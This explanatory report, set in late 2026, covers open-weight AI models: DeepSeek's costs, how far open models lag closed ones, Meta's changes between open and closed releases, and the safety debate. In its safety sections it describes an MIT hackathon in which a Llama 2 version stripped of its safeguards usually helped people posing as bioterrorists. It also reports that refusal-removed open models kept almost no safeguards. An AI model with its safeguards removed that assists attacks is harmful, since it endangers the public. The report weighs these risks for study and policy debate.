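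But the total covers only one successful run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. The table also doesn't list salaries or the purchase of the chips, although the run used 2,048 of them for nearly two months. It also excludes the cost of training the R1-type model whose answers DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. The Decoder's own account of more than 10,000 chips and some of the best-paid AI engineers in China describes a much more expensive operation than Karpathy's joke implies.

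The published cost of R1 can be misunderstood in the same way, because it excludes the base model. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, but its subheading gives only $300,000 as the cost of making the model. DeepSeek also told the reviewers of its R1 paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

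V3 was still cheap. The $63 million figure for GPT-4 in Schreiner's report on the leak is about the fairest comparison, because it also covers only the computing for training. V3 cost about one eleventh as much and came out 21 months later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training its foundational models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News, but that figure may not cover the same things as DeepSeek's.

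### The gap in late 2026

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka made the newest measurement in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on an index of many tests.

| Open-weight model | Days behind on release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
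| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The open models' lag behind the closed ones keeps growing until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, and by December 3 its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. It scored 337 points, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, led the American open-weight models with 323 points and was about six months behind the closed models.

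These figures do not show the gap steadily narrowing. Meta's Llama 3.1 was about as close to the closed models in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was this November. However, Llama's 71-day lag reaches back to the start of Raschka's chart in May 2024, so the true lag could have been longer. The research group Epoch AI found no narrowing either. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

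Cloutier and colleagues, by contrast, argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. A revised R1 needed eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, and Kimi K2.6 needed less than five to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. The two findings are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time taken to reach a fixed target, while Raschka and Epoch AI measure the distance to closed models that keep improving, now with a new release every 51 days on average. The halving is also based on only three eras and depends on which models one chooses to mark the start of each.

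DeepSeek is no longer the open-weight leader in capability, but it remains hard to beat on price. Simon Willison, a programmer who tries out new models on his blog, described its V4 models as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". At the end of July 2026, the smaller V4-Flash cost about three cents per task on one index, while the models that outscored it cost from 40 cents to three dollars. DeepSeek raised its prices the next month, multiplying the price of the text its models produce by 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Even if the whole cost of a task had risen by the larger factor, it would be only about 13 cents. In August DeepSeek also overtook Google in the number of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

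Mistral has had a harder time. In December 2025 its Large 3 was nearly level with the best Chinese open models in a ranking based on users' votes, but it scored 40 on an index of tests where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 66. Mistral released the weights of its successor, the trillion-parameter Large 4, in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on Raschka's index in December, so Large 4 is presumably some way behind it.

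An average over many tests also hides large differences between tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla, which champions open models, reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro found 41 percent of the facts hidden in a very long text, compared with 89 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because developers can train a model specifically for well-known public tests.

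All of these measurements count from a closed model's public release. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, so an open-weight developer three months behind the public models may be considerably further behind what the closed laboratories already have.

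## Why did Meta release its models, and what are the safety arguments for and against?

The Stanford researchers could build Alpaca only because Meta had given academics access to LLaMA. From 2023 to 2025, Meta spent billions of dollars on AI and let almost anyone download the resulting models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave safety as one reason for releasing them. The Decoder also pointed to commercial reasons, which fit the company's later changes in strategy better.

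### Meta's reasons

In June 2023, Matthias Bastian reported in The Decoder on Zuckerberg's comments at an internal meeting and on Lex Fridman's podcast. Zuckerberg argued that releasing models openly was the best way to get feedback on their safety, and that working with outsiders would improve Meta's own technology. In response to safety concerns, he said that AI systems were still fairly limited and that Google and OpenAI had much larger ones. He also wanted "a diverse array of AIs" for people with different interests. But he said he would have to reconsider open release if AI reached superintelligence, meaning abilities well beyond human ones.

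Llama 2 followed in July. The first LLaMA's licence had ruled out commercial use, but Llama 2's allowed it for companies with up to 700 million monthly users. Bastian reported in The Decoder that the download included a responsible-use guide and rules on acceptable use, and that Meta was "hedging its open-source bet" with endorsements from outside experts. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was Meta's partner and apparently wanted a place in both the open and the closed market. Bastian wrote that the release was expected to slow OpenAI's growth and could help Meta build its own AI ecosystem on the work of open-source developers.

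In an unsigned July 2024 report on Llama 3.1 405B, The Decoder wrote that Meta was probably giving away such an expensive model to attract developers, as Google had done with Android. The developers' improvements would also benefit Meta's own products, such as its AI assistant. Free models weaken competitors too, especially OpenAI and other companies that only sell models. Microsoft and Google suffer less because they have other businesses, such as cloud computing.

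The licence fits this analysis because its 700-million-user limit mainly affected Meta's largest rivals. Everyone else could use Llama 3.1 commercially and train other models on its output.

### Did Llama come to lead the industry?

In an open letter accompanying Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg compared open AI to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed versions of Unix. He expected future Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025. The Decoder reported this forecast without disputing it, but doubted that Llama 3.1 had made much progress in combining logical reasoning with the knowledge and language skills of large models. This criticism was perceptive, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months after Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek, rather than Meta, released the open-weight rival to it in January 2025.

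Zuckerberg's forecast was wrong. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and drew criticism for weak test results, and people inside Meta accused the company of manipulating benchmarks. Its two models scored 18 and 13 points on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. A year later Meta's next model scored 52, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta also delayed Behemoth, its largest open model, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). It then started a new model family called Muse. Since then, other companies' open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones but have not overtaken them.

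### From open to closed and back

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was saying that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He cited the risks of superintelligence, the condition he had set two years earlier. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first model without open weights.

The Decoder suggested that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because its enormous spending on AI had to start paying for itself. Shortly before the release, Axios' *Scoop* had reported that Meta would keep some of its largest models proprietary and release versions of others after checking that they added no new level of risk. Axios described this as a hedge and noted that Alibaba had also kept its most powerful new Qwen models closed. Safety and profit both favoured keeping Muse Spark closed, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which mattered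 more.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the model's catastrophic risks were acceptable "for release in Meta AI", the company's own service. That conclusion relied partly on the service's safeguards, so it did not show that the weights would be safe to publish.

In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with the small Muse Glimmer models. Zuckerberg explained the decision in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He now expected superintelligence within a few years, and argued that its arrival made wide distribution more important rather than being a reason for caution. He promised to release only "some" models openly. He also asked the US government to loosen restrictions on training data and defended distillation, saying that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

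Meta again had commercial reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that it wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It had also fallen behind an open Chinese model, Kimi K3, and it is hard to charge for a closed model when customers can download a better one. When Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed at the time, it left K3 out of its published comparison despite having tested against it. The Decoder pointed out that K3 was well ahead of Spark 1.2 on one of the tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

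Meta had promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It released them as Muse Spark Open on October 15, a little over nine weeks later. PyTorch, a software project whose tools developers can use to adapt the model, titled its announcement *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), which confirms that this is the promised version.

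Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Meta says that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take about 1,630 gigabytes, so Meta must mean a compressed version. The model is no longer the most capable US open-weight model, since Amazon's Ergo led that group on Raschka's index in December.

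| Date | Model | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Research only, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public; commercial use up to 700 million monthly users |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Public; same user limit |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Public, with restrictions in the European Union |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public; limited commercial terms |

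### What Schreiner reported about safety

In his March 2023 report on Alpaca for The Decoder, Schreiner wrote that the Stanford team had added a content filter and a watermark to its online demo to prevent misuse. His own conclusions about Alpaca concerned OpenAI's business, and he is not known to have said in a signed article whether companies should release weights.

The filter used an OpenAI service to block harmful text, and the watermark was a hidden statistical pattern to help others recognise Alpaca's output. Schreiner did not mention how limited these precautions were. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could get around both by using the weights once they were public, or by training a similar model themselves. They took the demo down on March 21, soon after its launch, citing "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", as The Stanford Daily reported.

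The team still defended publishing its data and code. It had already described a simple recipe that others could follow, so it believed the files added little risk while letting academics study the faults of such models. Most later defences of open weights also compare a release with what people could already do without it. This argument weakens when a new model can do something that no earlier public model could.

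### The case against release

A company that runs a closed model can add filters, watch for suspicious requests, block users and correct mistakes. A company that publishes a model's weights loses most of this control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, says that "[o]pen-weight AI models come with no undo button." Licences are a weak substitute for the lost control. The report cites allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

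Defenders of open weights value the same permanence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes them as the only way a user can truly own an AI, since the owner of a closed model can change the rules at any time. It also acknowledges that a company cannot then keep criminals out. Zuckerberg argued in 2023 that the models were not yet capable enough for this to matter much. That was a reasonable argument for LLaMA, but it will stop applying as models become more capable, as Zuckerberg's own remark about superintelligence implied.

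The other main objection is that people can remove a model's safeguards. Jonathan Kemper covered a study of this problem for The Decoder in 2023. At a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 17 participants posed as bioterrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one without. The version with safeguards refused almost all openly malicious requests, while the other usually cooperated.

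In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would help people acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. No participant in their study arrived at a complete plan. Kemper writes that several came very close, but according to the paper only one did. The researchers also thought that the models of the time were arguably not yet dangerous enough for open release to do more harm than good.

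They proposed a law that would make developers liable if their published weights contributed to a catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, whoever carried out the attack. The same would apply if a developer failed to prevent the theft of its weights. They feared that without such a law, only the unknown person who had removed the safeguards would be liable. Developers would also have to buy insurance. Insurers would charge more for dangerous models and little for models with no dangerous abilities, which would give developers a reason to pay for thorough safety tests. The idea resembles the rules for nuclear power plants, whose owners are liable for accidents regardless of fault.

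Critics objected that the study had no comparison group that used only web search. Participants could also search the web while they questioned the models, so the results do not show how much the models added. Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that language models make the information easier for non-experts to find and understand, and that this affects what people attempt.

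This reply is plausible, but the experiment did not measure the effect. It did show that a developer cannot rely on safeguards after publishing the weights, and a comparison group would not have changed that result. The claim about future models is a prediction that assumes AI will keep improving. AI did keep improving, but better models do not by themselves give an attacker laboratory skills or materials.

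Kemper also reported experts' reactions. The AI researcher Gary Marcus found the result alarming. The geneticist Nikki Teran said that the radical solution was not to publish the weights at all. She was not entirely an outsider, since the paper thanks her for comments. Yann LeCun, who also had an interest in the matter as Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, thought that critics were overstating the risks.

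Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights. Meta reports "strong safeguards" in the areas it tested and says the model met the company's thresholds for release. The hackathon suggests that a more useful test would measure how dangerous the model is after someone has removed those safeguards. The announcement does not mention such a test, although Meta has promised a full evaluation report.

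### The case for release

Zuckerberg's first safety argument was that outsiders can scrutinize open models, and it has some merit. Researchers can run their own tests on an open-weight model without asking the company, as Will DePue did with the Chinese models. But companies can publish weights without publishing their safety tests. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released its newest models without a public assessment under its own safety framework.

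In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg also compared open models with open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. He said the AI platform Hugging Face had used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. This is a good argument for letting defenders have capable models. The comparison works less well for flaws in the models themselves, because people who run vulnerable software usually want the corrected version, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old one.

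LeCun put more weight on the concentration of power. He told critics of open models that regulating such models would benefit a few corporations, and that the real risk was these corporations taking control of AI. Zuckerberg developed the idea in his essay with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He expects the same of computer security, where a single attacker with superintelligence could break into almost anything, but widespread access would let people strengthen every system.

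The example works because a lawsuit has two sides with similar means, but biology may be different. Gopal and colleagues call biotechnology "offense-dominant", meaning attacking is easier than defending. They note that the virus behind COVID-19 spread around the world within weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year. Giving everyone the same model would not remove that delay.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that more humility is needed about biology. He proposed controlling physical materials, which he thinks are easier to regulate than knowledge, and speeding up the approval of new treatments. He also observed that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He said he would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. But Meta could then change only its next release, not the models people had already downloaded.

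A closed model can also spread access by reaching billions of people through a free app, which is how Meta plans to distribute much of its AI. Publishing the weights makes users less dependent on the provider, but it does not give everyone the means to build a competing model. Gopal and colleagues noted in 2023 that only a few well-funded organisations could afford to train a model as large as Llama 2. LeCun's argument therefore applies more to control over the use of AI than to control over its development.

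Zuckerberg offered to limit his own power by having Meta's board of directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This could be a real check, although the Muse Spark Open announcement does not mention the board.

### How much misuse has there been?

Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as proof of safety, because models were improving quickly and nobody was systematically watching for when they became dangerous. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model's weights are public, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

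In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published newer evidence from a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse. The results were poor across the models tested, and open-weight versions that people had altered to prevent refusals had almost no safeguards left. This supports the MIT group's findings about Llama 2. The test is better evidence of the models' willingness to help than of how many attacks they have made possible.

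Misuse of open-weight models has already caused serious harm, though the debate about bioterrorism can make it seem hypothetical. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Stephen Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that offenders prefer open models for making sexual abuse images of children. They can run these models on their own devices, where no company can moderate or detect what they produce.

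Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers decide how openly to release each model based on its risks and the evidence that it is safe. Some companies already do something similar. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of its open model gpt-oss in 2025 partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. But companies had no common standard in 2025, so one could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. One company's caution achieves little once someone else has published an equally capable model. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, so Meta could not have kept that level of capability from anyone by holding back Muse Spark Open.
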